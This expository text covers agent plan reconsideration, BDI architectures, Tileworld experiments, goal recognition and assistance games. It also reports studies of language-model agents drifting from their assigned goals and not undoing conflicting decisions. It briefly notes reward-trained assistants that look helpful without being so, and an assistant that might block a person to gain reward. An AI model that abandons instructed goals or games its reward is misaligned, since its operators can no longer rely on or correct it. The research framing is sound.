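In Jason, a widely used interpreter for AgentSpeak, the failed action makes the subgoal fail, which creates the event `-!labelled(P)`. The interpreter then looks for a rule triggered by that event. If the programmer has written one that gets the label from the copy shop next door, the robot has its label at 16:35, continues with `carry(P)` and arrives at 16:50. If there is no such rule, the failure moves up to the goal that needed the label, and the interpreter looks for a rule for `-!at_depot(P)`, which might tell Ana. If that is missing too, the robot drops the whole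 errand. The failure can move up because the intention records what each step is for.

By default, AgentSpeak responds when an action fails but does very little to reconsider a plan that is going wrong without any failed action. Suppose the tape keeps tearing and packing takes 45 minutes. Every step still succeeds, but the label isn't ready until 16:50 and the robot reaches the depot at 17:05. The condition `M >= 40` was true at 16:00, when the robot chose the rule, and the interpreter doesn't test it again. A programmer can add a test before `carry(P)` that 15 minutes remain, but has to anticipate the need for it.

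### Filter and override

The architecture of Bratman and colleagues is designed to let an agent notice important news without weighing every option. It has two components that work in parallel. A compatibility filter compares each new option with the adopted plans and blocks it if it conflicts with them. A filter override mechanism holds a list of conditions under which the agent considers a conflicting option anyway.

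The compatibility filter has to be fast, so it may have to be imperfect. It could compare only times and places, which a program can do in polynomial time. Bratman and colleagues call a filter "leaky" if it lets through some options that conflict with the plan, and "clogged" if it stops some that don't. A filter that ignored the robot's battery would be leaky, because it would let through vacuuming at 15:00 even though the robot would then run out of power on the way to the depot. A filter that compared only times would be clogged, because it would stop the robot from buying stamps at 16:10 even if the depot sold them.

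The override conditions for this errand might be that Ana cancels, the route is closed, or the courier becomes free of charge. A one-euro price cut meets none of these conditions, so the robot ignores it. If the courier became free of charge, the robot would choose again between the courier and walking, though it might still decide to walk. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when a conflicting option makes it reconsider, and bold when it carries on with its plan.

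Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment, illustrates the results. Rosie has to fix a terminal with a dead display. The robot assumes the picture tube has burnt out and brings a replacement.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Was it worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Reconsiders, turns up the contrast | Yes, this saves a tube for very little thought |
| The old tube can be repaired, which is slightly better | Reconsiders at length, repairs it | No, the thinking cost more than the repair saved |
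| The old tube can be repaired but is near the end of its life | Reconsiders, replaces it as planned | No, the thinking changed nothing |
| A spare tube is lying there, worse than the one Rosie brought | Carries on | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing them is easy | Carries on | No, a quick comparison would have paid |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would hold up important work | Carries on | Yes |

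In the last case, Rosie installs the worse of two available tubes, but Bratman and colleagues say this doesn't count against Rosie's design. An evaluator who looked only at the choice of tube would wrongly conclude that Rosie was too stubborn.

The six cases come down to one comparison. Let p be the probability that reconsidering would change the plan, g the average gain if it did, and c the cost of the thinking, including whatever the agent could have done in the meantime. Reconsidering is worthwhile on average when

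p · g > c.

An agent usually can't know p and g precisely without doing the deliberation it hopes to avoid. Bratman and colleagues point out that a perfect override mechanism would also be odd, because an agent that reconsidered only when this would lead to a worthwhile change could skip the deliberation and take the new option every time.

Real override conditions are therefore rough, and designers can only tune them to do well on average. If picture tubes are expensive, Rosie should usually reconsider before using one, even though this will sometimes waste time. If one tube is much like another, Rosie should usually carry on. Making Rosie more cautious means fewer missed opportunities but more fruitless thinking. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own thresholds when it detects too much of either.

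For the parcel, the right threshold also changes during the afternoon. If a forecast of heavy rain arrives at 14:55, it may be worth some thought, because the robot can still book the courier. The same forecast arriving at 15:05 is worth much less thought, because the courier, the main alternative, is no longer available and g is close to zero. It would make sense for the robot to review its plan shortly before 15:00, even if nothing has happened.

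### How often to replan

Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced Tileworld in 1990 to study such trade-offs experimentally. Tileworld is a simulated grid on which an agent fills holes with tiles while obstacles, tiles and holes appear and disappear. The experimenter sets how fast the world changes and how the agent controls its reasoning.

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version of Tileworld in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). They removed the tiles, so an agent scored by reaching a hole. The agent always knew where every hole was, without spending time on sensing, and planned a route to one hole at a time. They varied how long planning took and how fast the world changed, and compared agents that replanned after every step, after every four steps, or only at the end of the plan. They ran five games for each data point.

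Simple arithmetic shows how much replanning can cost. Suppose the agent is 12 steps from a hole, each step takes one unit of time, and the hole stays where it is:

| Agent | Plans made | Total time if a plan takes 4 units | Total time if a plan takes 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replans only at the end | 1 | 4 + 12 = 16 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| Replans every 4 steps | 3 | 12 + 12 = 24 | 3 + 12 = 15 |
| Replans every step | 12 | 48 + 12 = 60 | 12 + 12 = 24 |

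With slow planning, the most cautious agent spends 44 of its 60 units replanning a route it already had. Kinny and Georgeff found that frequent replanning did badly when planning was slow. It did relatively better as the world changed faster, because an old plan was then more likely to lead to a hole that had disappeared. Still, a bold agent that replanned only when its target vanished beat the more cautious agents throughout.

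This bold agent did well because it separated checking from replanning. If the hole vanishes after two steps, an agent that never checks needlessly walks ten more steps, and one that replans every four steps walks two more. The agent that watches its target stops at once and replans only when it needs to. The simplified game made this look easier than it is, since watching the target used no resources. Ana's robot cannot see the depot from the kitchen, so it has to look at a website or telephone someone to find out that the depot is closing early.

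Georgeff uses these results to argue against both replanning at every change and never replanning, the two extremes he and Rao had rejected in their air traffic example. In a slowly changing world, software that never replans does better than software that constantly replans, but its performance falls quickly as the world changes faster. He attributes constant replanning to classical decision theory, but this is true only of a version that ignores the cost c of thinking. When the calculation includes c, the theory also implies that an agent should leave most plans alone.

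Five games per data point is a small sample, so Pollack's replication in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* is valuable. Its game also gave agents more to deliberate about. Tiles and holes had shapes, and a matching tile scored more points. Agents needed fuel and could stockpile tiles. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered anything before finishing its plan, while the least committed one stopped to weigh every change it perceived.

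The most committed agent did better on average than the least committed one at every rate of change. The difference was not enormous, but it was statistically significant at every rate except the slowest and the fastest. In the slowest world, the agents usually had enough time to think about everything, and scores varied widely from trial to trial. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly every task. Between these extremes, the advantage of commitment rose and then fell as the rate of change increased. A faster world presents more options and leaves less time to weigh them, which favours commitment, but it also makes each missed opportunity a greater loss. Increasing commitment beyond a certain point made no further difference.

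Pollack helped design the architecture she was testing, and both sets of experiments took place in an artificial world that suited it. The experiments are still good evidence that a moderately stubborn agent can outperform one that thinks about everything.

An MDP policy seems to avoid the problem altogether, since the agent only has to look up the action for its current state. The difficulty is in computing it. Simari and Parsons calculate that a simplified Tileworld with n × n squares has

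n² · 2^(n²)

states, because the agent can be on any square and each square may or may not have a hole. This gives 4,608 states for a 3 × 3 grid and over a million for a 4 × 4 grid, but about 10¹⁶ for a 7 × 7 grid. Simari and Parsons therefore tried approximations, such as a policy that considers only the one, two or three nearest holes. These did better than a BDI agent on a 7 × 7 grid. On a 20 × 20 grid the BDI agent did better. A designer can combine the two methods by using a policy for a small decision with known probabilities, such as whether to retry the printer or go to the copy shop, and stored intentions for the afternoon as a whole.

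### Goal drift in language-model agents

A language-model agent usually has no filter for deciding when to reconsider its plan. Its loop keeps the goal, the plan and the history in one text, which the model reads before choosing each step. The agent could reconsider too often, because every call to the model is a chance to reopen the plan, even if nothing important has happened. It could also reconsider too rarely, because the text contains a long record of what it has been doing, and the model may simply continue the pattern.

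Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment fund, where they gave an agent a goal such as maximising profits. As the agent traded, it received emails and news articles in favour of reducing carbon emissions, though none directly told it to change its goal. The drift score is the drop in the proportion of its available budget that the agent spent in line with its goal, compared with a run without this pressure. If that proportion falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

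When the instructions only stated the goal of maximising profits, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93, so all of them drifted a long way. Adding that this was their only goal and that they should ignore emissions nearly eliminated the drift. In these runs the agents reconsidered their goal too easily, and clearer instructions made them more likely to keep it.

A second experiment produced the opposite mistake. The agent's goal was now to reduce emissions, but it first had to pursue profit as a means to that end, and then switch back. Even with clear instructions, agents drifted more the longer the profit phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes). Agents also drifted more through inaction than through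 action, as they were more likely to keep old, polluting shares than to buy new ones. A household robot would make a similar mistake if it started tidying the hall cupboard to find the tape and kept tidying after finding it.

Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with a single repeated token, keeping the text equally long, most agents drifted much less, so the length of the text explains little. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies, which suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour. Most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

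*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated those experiments with newer models from 2025 and clear instructions. Under pressure alone, all of the newer models stayed with the profit goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. But when Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash took over from the weaker GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, they continued in the wrong direction. Models that reasoned at length before acting resisted this drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini resisted it consistently.

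In the version with a temporary goal, several models identified the right goal but did not undo earlier decisions that conflicted with it. They took over from GPT-4o mini ten steps after the end of a long first phase, then invested new money correctly but kept the old shares. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected everything within ten steps.

Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the agent's instructions after 15 steps, without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. If Ana edited an errand in the robot's settings, a robot that behaved like the first two models might carry on with the old errand because its history was full of it. It would be safer to tell the robot about the change in a new message, though Menon and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

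These results come from ten simulations per condition, and the models of late 2026 may do better. The drift score also measures only whether an agent has departed from its instructions, not whether it should have. In another of the simulations, an agent managing an emergency room queue is instructed to put insured patients first, and critically ill patients who wait have a 20% chance of dying at each step. An agent that starts treating the sickest patients first counts as drifting, though many people would say it had reconsidered for a very good reason. An override mechanism has to determine whether such a departure is justified.

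### How long agents can keep going

Performance on long tasks gives indirect evidence about how well agents manage their plans. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. Length here means how long a skilled person would take, and the model may be much faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons doubled every four months in METR's original plot. The update adds much longer tasks and shows some capabilities still improving exponentially.

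A long task gives an agent many chances to lose its goal or get stuck in a bad plan. The growth in time horizons therefore suggests that agents do so less often or recover better. We can't tell which from this growth, because a more capable model also makes fewer mistakes in the first place.

Most of the tasks involve software, where an agent can run a test and quickly learn that its approach has failed. Progress is weaker where nobody can check the answer automatically. Newsroom America describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent that judges the quality of its own work poorly will not reliably know when to change its approach.

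A 50% success rate is also too low for many errands. Ana would not give a parcel to a robot that delivered only half its parcels. For jobs she would delegate without checking, the relevant horizon is the length of task that an agent completes nearly every time, which is considerably shorter than the length it completes half the time.

### A language model inside a BDI loop

Some designers combine the two approaches by using a language model for some steps of the BDI loop and ordinary code for the rest. The model can turn messages into beliefs, generate options that nobody has written a recipe for, and weigh them. The code stores the goal and the adopted plan, runs the filter, and calls the model to deliberate only when an override condition is met.

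Suppose a neighbour writes at 14:40 that the bridge by the park is shut until six. The model turns this into a belief about the bridge. The code finds that the bridge is on the planned route. This meets one of its override conditions, so it prompts the model for alternatives. The model returns two, a longer route or the courier, and the code checks that there is time for either. A message about the neighbour's holiday would also have produced a belief, but the code would not have prompted the model for alternatives.

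The experiments on goal drift give some reason to expect this design to help. The code can write a fresh prompt for each decision from the current beliefs and intentions, so the model has less of its own past behaviour to copy. The unsold shares suggest that reminding the model of its goal would not be enough, and that the code should also check whether the state of the world matches the goal. Neither Arike and colleagues nor Menon and colleagues tested a hybrid, so this is an inference.

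The design has its own weaknesses. If the model misreads "shut until six" as "shut from six", the code will find no conflict and send the robot to a closed bridge. A fixed list of override conditions also misses whatever its author didn't foresee. A model that reads every message in full might detect that a marathon in the city centre threatens the walk, even though nobody listed marathons. One compromise is to ask a small, fast model whether each message threatens the current plan, and to start a full deliberation only if the answer is yes. That question then serves as the override, which designers have to tune like any other.

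### How too much and too little reconsideration show

An agent that reconsiders too often spends a large share of its time planning, leaves steps half finished, and changes its plans without new information. Ana's robot might favour the walk at 14:40, switch to the courier at 14:50 and back to the walk at 14:58, and have done neither by 15:00. Or it might unpack a finished parcel because it has found a slightly better box.

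An agent that reconsiders too little repeats actions that have already failed, such as sending the same label to a jammed printer, or continues an errand when the reason for it no longer applies. It may also make new decisions correctly but leave old ones unrevised, as the models did with their shares. If Ana changes the delivery address, such a robot would print the next label correctly but still send the parcel already labelled with the old address.

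Evaluators often can't tell from the result alone which mistake the agent made. A robot that reaches the depot at 17:05 may have spent too long comparing routes or may have failed to notice that packing was running late. Evaluators need a log of when the robot reconsidered and what happened each time. Many reconsiderations that left the plan unchanged, or changed it for a tiny gain, suggest that the robot is too cautious. To check whether it is too bold, evaluators can later run the full deliberation on a sample of the options that the filter rejected. If many would have been worth adopting even after allowing for the time deliberation would have taken, the override conditions are too strict.

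This is harder with a language-model agent, because its loop doesn't mark when it reopens a plan. Evaluators have to infer this from its actions, and their findings depend on the measure they choose. Arike and colleagues score an agent's purchases by adding up departures over the whole evaluation phase. Menon and colleagues score the agent's current state, so an agent that departs from its goal and comes back can return to a score of zero. That may be fair for a fund manager. But a robot that leaves the packing at 16:05 to reorganise the cupboard and returns to it at 16:30 would also end with a score of zero, even though the parcel would miss the 17:00 deadline.

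## Working out what the human partner is trying to do

Until now the robot has known what Ana wants because she gave it the errand, but people who work together rarely state every goal. Suppose that on another afternoon the parcel is ready to go, and Ana walks into the hall without a word. She may be taking the parcel to the depot, or she may be going to the shop and leaving the parcel for tomorrow. The robot has to work out which errand she has in mind before it can decide whether to bring her the parcel or her shopping bags. Researchers call this goal recognition, which means inferring someone's goal from what they do and say.

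### Planning run backwards

Goal recognition infers a person's goal from their actions, the reverse of planning, which searches for actions that achieve a given goal. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), Ramírez and Geffner showed that an ordinary planner can do both. On their account, a goal is likely if the person's actions are efficient steps towards it.

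The observer needs a list of possible goals and runs the planner twice for each. The first run finds c(G, O), the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the goal G and includes the observed actions O. The second finds c(G, ¬O), the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches G without including them. The difference is

Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, ¬O),

which is negative when the observed actions save effort. The probability of seeing these actions from someone with goal G is then

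P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · Δ(G, O))).

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses the more efficient option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, so the observer can't infer anything about her goal from her actions. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to multiply each P(O | G) by the prior P(G), how likely the goal was before the observer saw anything, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

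Suppose going through the hall is 2 minutes quicker than avoiding it if Ana is heading for the depot, and 2 minutes slower if she is heading for the shop. She goes to the depot on 30% of such afternoons, and β is 1.

| Ana's goal | Minutes through the hall | Minutes avoiding it | Δ | P(O \| G) | Prior | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 15 | 17 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.3 | 0.264 | 0.76 |
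| Shop | 10 | 8 | +2 | 0.12 | 0.7 | 0.084 | 0.24 |

Seeing Ana enter the hall raises the probability that her goal is the depot from 0.3 to 0.76. This result depends heavily on β, which somebody has to choose or estimate. The posterior is 0.54 with β = 0.5 and 0.96 with β = 2.

The observer needs the second planner run because, as Ramírez and Geffner explain, it isn't enough to check whether the observed actions lie on an optimal route to the goal. Suppose someone on a grid can't move diagonally and her first step is upwards. One possible goal is directly above her, and two others are above and to the side. The step lies on a shortest path to all three, so it rules none of them out. But it is still better evidence for the goal directly above, because she could just as well have started sideways if she were heading for one of the others.

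This method needs only a description of the available actions, whereas earlier methods usually needed a library of plans that people might follow. Ana's robot could therefore reuse the description it plans with. The planner needs no changes. The observer adds a fact to the description that becomes true once the observed actions have happened in order, then asks the planner for some plans in which that fact ends up true and others in which it ends up false.

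Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of task. In one, an observer saw some of an agent's moves as it stacked lettered blocks, and had to guess which of 20 words the agent was spelling. With an optimal planner, the true word was always ranked most likely, though often tied with others. About six words tied after 10% of the moves, and about two after half. This took around 20 minutes or more per problem. A fast planner that stopped at the first plan it found needed under a minute, but after half the moves the true word was ranked most likely, alone or tied, only 54% of the time. On a kitchen task with three possible goals, the fast planner took about a second and did almost as well as the optimal one.

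These tests favoured the method, because a planner had also produced the behaviour to recognise. The formula also compares only the best plan that includes the observed actions with the best plan that doesn't. If Ana had four equally quick ways to the shop and only one went through the hall, the formula would give that one a probability of 0.5, although 0.25 would be more sensible. The method also assumes that the outcome of each action is certain and that the person and the observer both know the starting situation. *Active Goal Recognition* (2019) points out that the observer in such methods is passive, whereas a household robot can move to where it can see whether Ana picks up the parcel.

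### Inverse planning and human judgement

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, asked whether people themselves recognise goals by a similar calculation. They modelled the person as planning in an MDP and usually, but not always, choosing the best action. Bayes' rule then runs this model backwards:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) · P(goal | environment).

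This method is called Bayesian inverse planning. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The parameter β again sets how consistently the person picks good actions.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through simple mazes with three marked destinations and, when the animation paused, rated how likely each destination was. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged where the dot had been heading at an earlier point. Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with three versions of inverse planning and a simple rule of thumb.

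| Assumption about the dot | Correlation with ratings during the walk | Correlation with ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| It has one fixed goal but may visit another place first | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Its goal may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Its goal is whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Inverse planning with changing goals fits people's judgments best, but the rule of thumb in the last row comes close with far less computation. The two differ mainly when the latest step is ambiguous but the earlier path is not. In some mazes, the dot moved around a wall even though going through a gap in it would have been a shorter way to destination B. When its next steps fitted A and B equally well, people still rated A almost twice as likely, because a dot heading for B would have used the gap. Under the rule of thumb, A and B were about equally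 likely. Ana's robot could therefore often infer her goal from her latest movement alone, but it would miss that she had just walked past the shopping bags without picking them up.

High correlations here mean that the model agrees with human observers, who can be wrong about someone's goal. Unlike a robot in a real kitchen, the participants also knew the possible destinations and saw the whole maze.

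### People who plan badly or change their minds

An earlier version of Ramírez and Geffner's method assumed that people plan perfectly and kept only goals for which the person's actions were part of an optimal plan, so a small detour could eliminate every goal. With a finite β, a detour makes a goal less likely without ruling it out.

The best-fitting model of Baker and colleagues allows for changes of mind. The goal may change after each action with a fixed probability, so old evidence gradually counts for less. Suppose the robot allows a 10% chance that Ana has switched errands since she entered the hall. Before it sees anything new, its probability that she is going to the depot falls from 0.76 to 0.76 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.1 = 0.71. A robot that ruled out any change would keep trying to explain her new behaviour by her old goal.

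Many human mistakes come from not thinking far enough ahead, and random noise is still a poor description of them. Ana, for example, might use the last roll of tape on a birthday present and then be unable to close the parcel. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models people as planners who do a limited amount of search, act, and then plan again. An observer with this model can infer a goal from behaviour that includes backtracking or an irreversible failure. The robot could conclude that Ana wanted to send the parcel today even though she has just made that impossible.

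All of these calculations start from a list of goals, but nobody can list everything Ana might want. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) proposes candidate goals from what the observer sees and then filters them by inverse planning. When somebody puts the letter block "i" on top of "n", for example, the method proposes "pink" as a word they may be spelling. This keeps the number of candidates manageable, but inverse planning can't recover a goal that the first step misses.

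### Adding what the person says

Suppose Ana puts two boxes on the table and asks a robot, "Can you get the tape?" Each box takes a whole roll, so she needs two, although she hasn't said so. The robot may bring only one if it considers just her words, and if it considers just her actions, it may not realise that she wants help.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, a system that combines evidence from a person's actions and words. It assumes that the person has made a joint plan for herself and the assistant, carries out her own part, and mentions a few important steps aloud. A language model estimates how likely her sentence would be if she had particular steps in mind. CLIPS uses Bayes' rule to combine this estimate with the evidence from her actions, and the assistant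 then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain possible.

The robot has to exclude its own behaviour from the evidence about Ana's goal. If it treats that behaviour as part of the joint plan, it may conclude that because it has been standing still, Ana must be pursuing a goal that needs no help. CLIPS avoids this error by updating only on what the person does and says.

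Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a person wants one of four gems behind locked doors and an assistant can fetch keys or open doors. They also gave 100 people 15 of the puzzles each. A second set of 25 problems involved household tasks such as laying a table.

| Method | Probability given to the true goal, puzzles | Share of chosen help that was right, puzzles | Probability given to the true goal, household |
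|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | Not tested |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | Not tested |

Actions alone were barely informative in these puzzles, where guessing among four gems would give the true goal a probability of 0.25. An assistant that followed instructions literally produced joint plans about one and a half times as long as those of CLIPS. In one puzzle, the person asks for a single red key although two red doors block the way, and CLIPS fetches both keys. In another, two doors fit the request, and CLIPS opens the one that helps the person get either of two likely gems.

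The results support combining words and actions more strongly than they support using CLIPS in a kitchen. In the tests of helpfulness, the simulated person followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes. CLIPS checks every goal on a fixed list, which becomes impractical as the list grows, and it never asks a question. GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, is now several generations old.

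### Assistance games

CLIPS approximately solves a version of an assistance game, in which only the person knows at the start what reward the two share. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define the game by the following parts:

- a set of states S, and a set of actions for the human, Aᴴ, and for the assistant, Aᴿ;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, where θ stands for what the person wants;
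- a distribution p(s₁, θ) from which chance draws the starting state and the goal;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), which say how the two actions together change the state;
- a shared reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) and, as in any MDP, a discount factor γ.

The human's policy π_H chooses actions from the state and θ. The assistant's policy π_R can use only the history of states and actions, because it never sees θ. Both players want to maximise

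J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ],

where E is the average over goals, outcomes and choices, and the sum runs over the time steps t. For a fixed human policy, the assistant faces a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is an MDP in which the agent can't see part of the state. The hidden part here is what the person wants.

In such a game, learning about θ helps the machine because better-informed actions earn more of the reward it shares with the person. Suppose the right help saves Ana 3 minutes and the wrong help delays her by 3. The robot can act at once, wait to see whether she goes through the hall, or ask her, which takes half a minute of her time.

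| What the robot does | Expected minutes saved |
|---|---|
| Brings the shopping bags at once | 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.20 |
| Watches, then brings the likelier thing | 2.28 |
| Asks, then brings the right thing | 3 − 0.5 = 2.50 |
| Watches, and asks only if she enters the hall | 2.61 |

The robot loses almost nothing by watching Ana, and what it sees changes what it does. If she avoids the hall, the robot is about 95% sure that her goal is the shop, so it has little left to learn. If she enters the hall, enough doubt remains to make a question worthwhile. Ana shares the reward too, so she has a reason to make her goal easy to infer. The general choice between asking and acting is part of the question of who decides, as is the off-switch game, which is about letting a person stop the machine.

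Laidlaw and colleagues contrast assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training assistants on people's ratings of their answers. An assistant trained on ratings can be rewarded for looking helpful when it isn't. In an assistance game the reward depends on θ itself, so fooling the person doesn't increase it. This advantage exists only if the training reward matches what people want, and somebody still has to write that reward and supply a model of how people behave.

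### AssistanceZero

Earlier work had solved assistance games only with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, set in a simplified version of the block-building computer game Minecraft. A person builds a house by following a transparent blueprint, while an assistant that can't see the blueprint tries to help. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds a point, and each incorrect one subtracts a point.

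An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing because its early guesses were mostly wrong and lost points. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The search requires the result and value of each move, but for an assistant these depend on what the person will do next and what she wants, which are both unknown. AssistanceZero's network therefore also predicts the person's next action and which block she wants in each place. The search uses these predictions to estimate how useful each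 of the assistant's actions would be.

| Assistant, tested with a simulated person | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant then worked with 16 real people. Each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for the human expert.

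Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high, the person removed a single block, and the assistant removed the rest of the extra layer. Watching the person is therefore still useful after a wrong guess, because a correction is also evidence about the goal.

This is good evidence that assistance games can work with an enormous number of goals, but the setting was favourable. The goal never changed during a game, every useful action put a block in the right place, and the assistant couldn't ask questions in words. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with another model playing the user, but have not tested this.

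### When the model of the person is false

The accuracy of the robot's 0.76 estimate depends on its assumptions about Ana. Suppose she keeps her keys in the hall and goes there before every errand. Her trip there is then no evidence of her destination, and the probability of the depot should stay at 0.3. If the robot's model omits this habit and treats each trip to the hall as new evidence of the same strength, three trips raise its probability for the depot above 99%, leaving the robot little reason to ask her.

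False assumptions about Ana's beliefs cause similar errors. At 15:10 she looks for the courier's telephone number because she thinks bookings close at 15:30. A robot that assumes she knows what it knows will not see the call as a way of sending the parcel, and may conclude that she has given up on sending it.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested how much the model of the person matters. They built eight models of a Minecraft player. Some only maximised reward, some imitated recordings of five people, and the rest combined imitation with planning. The table shows one or two of each kind. Prediction error measures how badly a model predicted real people's actions.

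| Model of the person | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward maximiser (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

An assistant was trained with each of the eight models of the human partner and then tested with all eight. The assistants trained with the two reward maximisers did worst. One of these two models included the random noise that researchers often add to make a rational agent more human, so adding noise wasn't enough to fix the problem. Combining imitation with planning produced the best assistants. The recordings used for imitation covered only 18 games, which suggests that even a little data on how people behave is valuable.

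### How well language models infer a partner's goals

A language model has learned much about human behaviour from text, so it may not need a hand-built model of Ana. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tested this on 20 puzzles based on those of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. In each, a simulated person moved, gave an instruction and left the rest to the assistant. Eight instructions were clear, six were incomplete and six were ambiguous. The study compared three language models with 52 students, who each solved ten puzzles.

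| Assistant | Examples supplied | Identified the goal | Produced the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 explained puzzles | 80% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 2 explained puzzles | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 7 worked solutions | 85% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 explained puzzles | 60% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7 worked solutions | 80% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 7 worked solutions | 30% | 30% |

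With nearly the same information as the students, GPT-4o found the goal far less often. It matched them only when given more examples and extra rules, including an instruction to infer which gem the person wanted. The difference between 80% and 85% on 20 puzzles is one puzzle, so Saad and colleagues have good evidence that a well-prompted model can match people on these puzzles, but hardly any that it beats them. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may need less help.

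*Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied 25 pairs of people reproducing a route on a map. One partner could see the route and described it in text messages, and the other drew it. Afterwards, the participants reviewed their 2,987 actions and recorded for each one what they had been doing, what they thought the team's goal was, and whether they thought their partner had understood.

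Six models then tried to predict these records from the history of the session. The four general-purpose models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, correctly predicted the drawers' view of their partner 67% to 76% of the time. A program that always answered "understood and aligned" would do nearly as well overall, because about 65% of the labels in an average test session were "understood and aligned". For the partners who described the route, accuracy was only 34% to 58%. A model with 4 billion parameters that Chen and colleagues had trained on other sessions reached 84% for the drawers, but it predicted the describers' views no better than the large models did.

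In this dataset, the label for a partner's "intent" records whether she seemed to have understood, not what she was trying to achieve, so the scores measure something narrower than goal recognition. Giving GPT-5.5 the participants' actual records barely improved its predictions of the drawers' next type of action, from 56% to 58% in one condition and from 59% to 61% in the other. Knowing that someone is "executing the agreed plan" doesn't reveal whether she will next draw a line or send a message.

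Tracking what a person is trying to do over an afternoon is also harder than judging it correctly once. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that a language model may give a plausible account of someone's intentions without keeping it consistent or revising it when new evidence arrives. They propose using the model to generate interpretations and storing each one in a separate, explicit record with its evidence, uncertainty and history.

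For Ana's robot, such a record might read "depot, 0.76, because she entered the hall at 15:25". When she picks up the shopping bags, the program can find the belief that needs changing and the reason recorded for that belief. This resembles the BDI loop with a language model inside it, with Ana's goals stored alongside the robot's own. Mirsky and colleagues present the design as a promising direction but report no test of it. The evidence from CLIPS is encouraging because it also uses a language model to interpret sentences and keeps the probabilities elsewhere.

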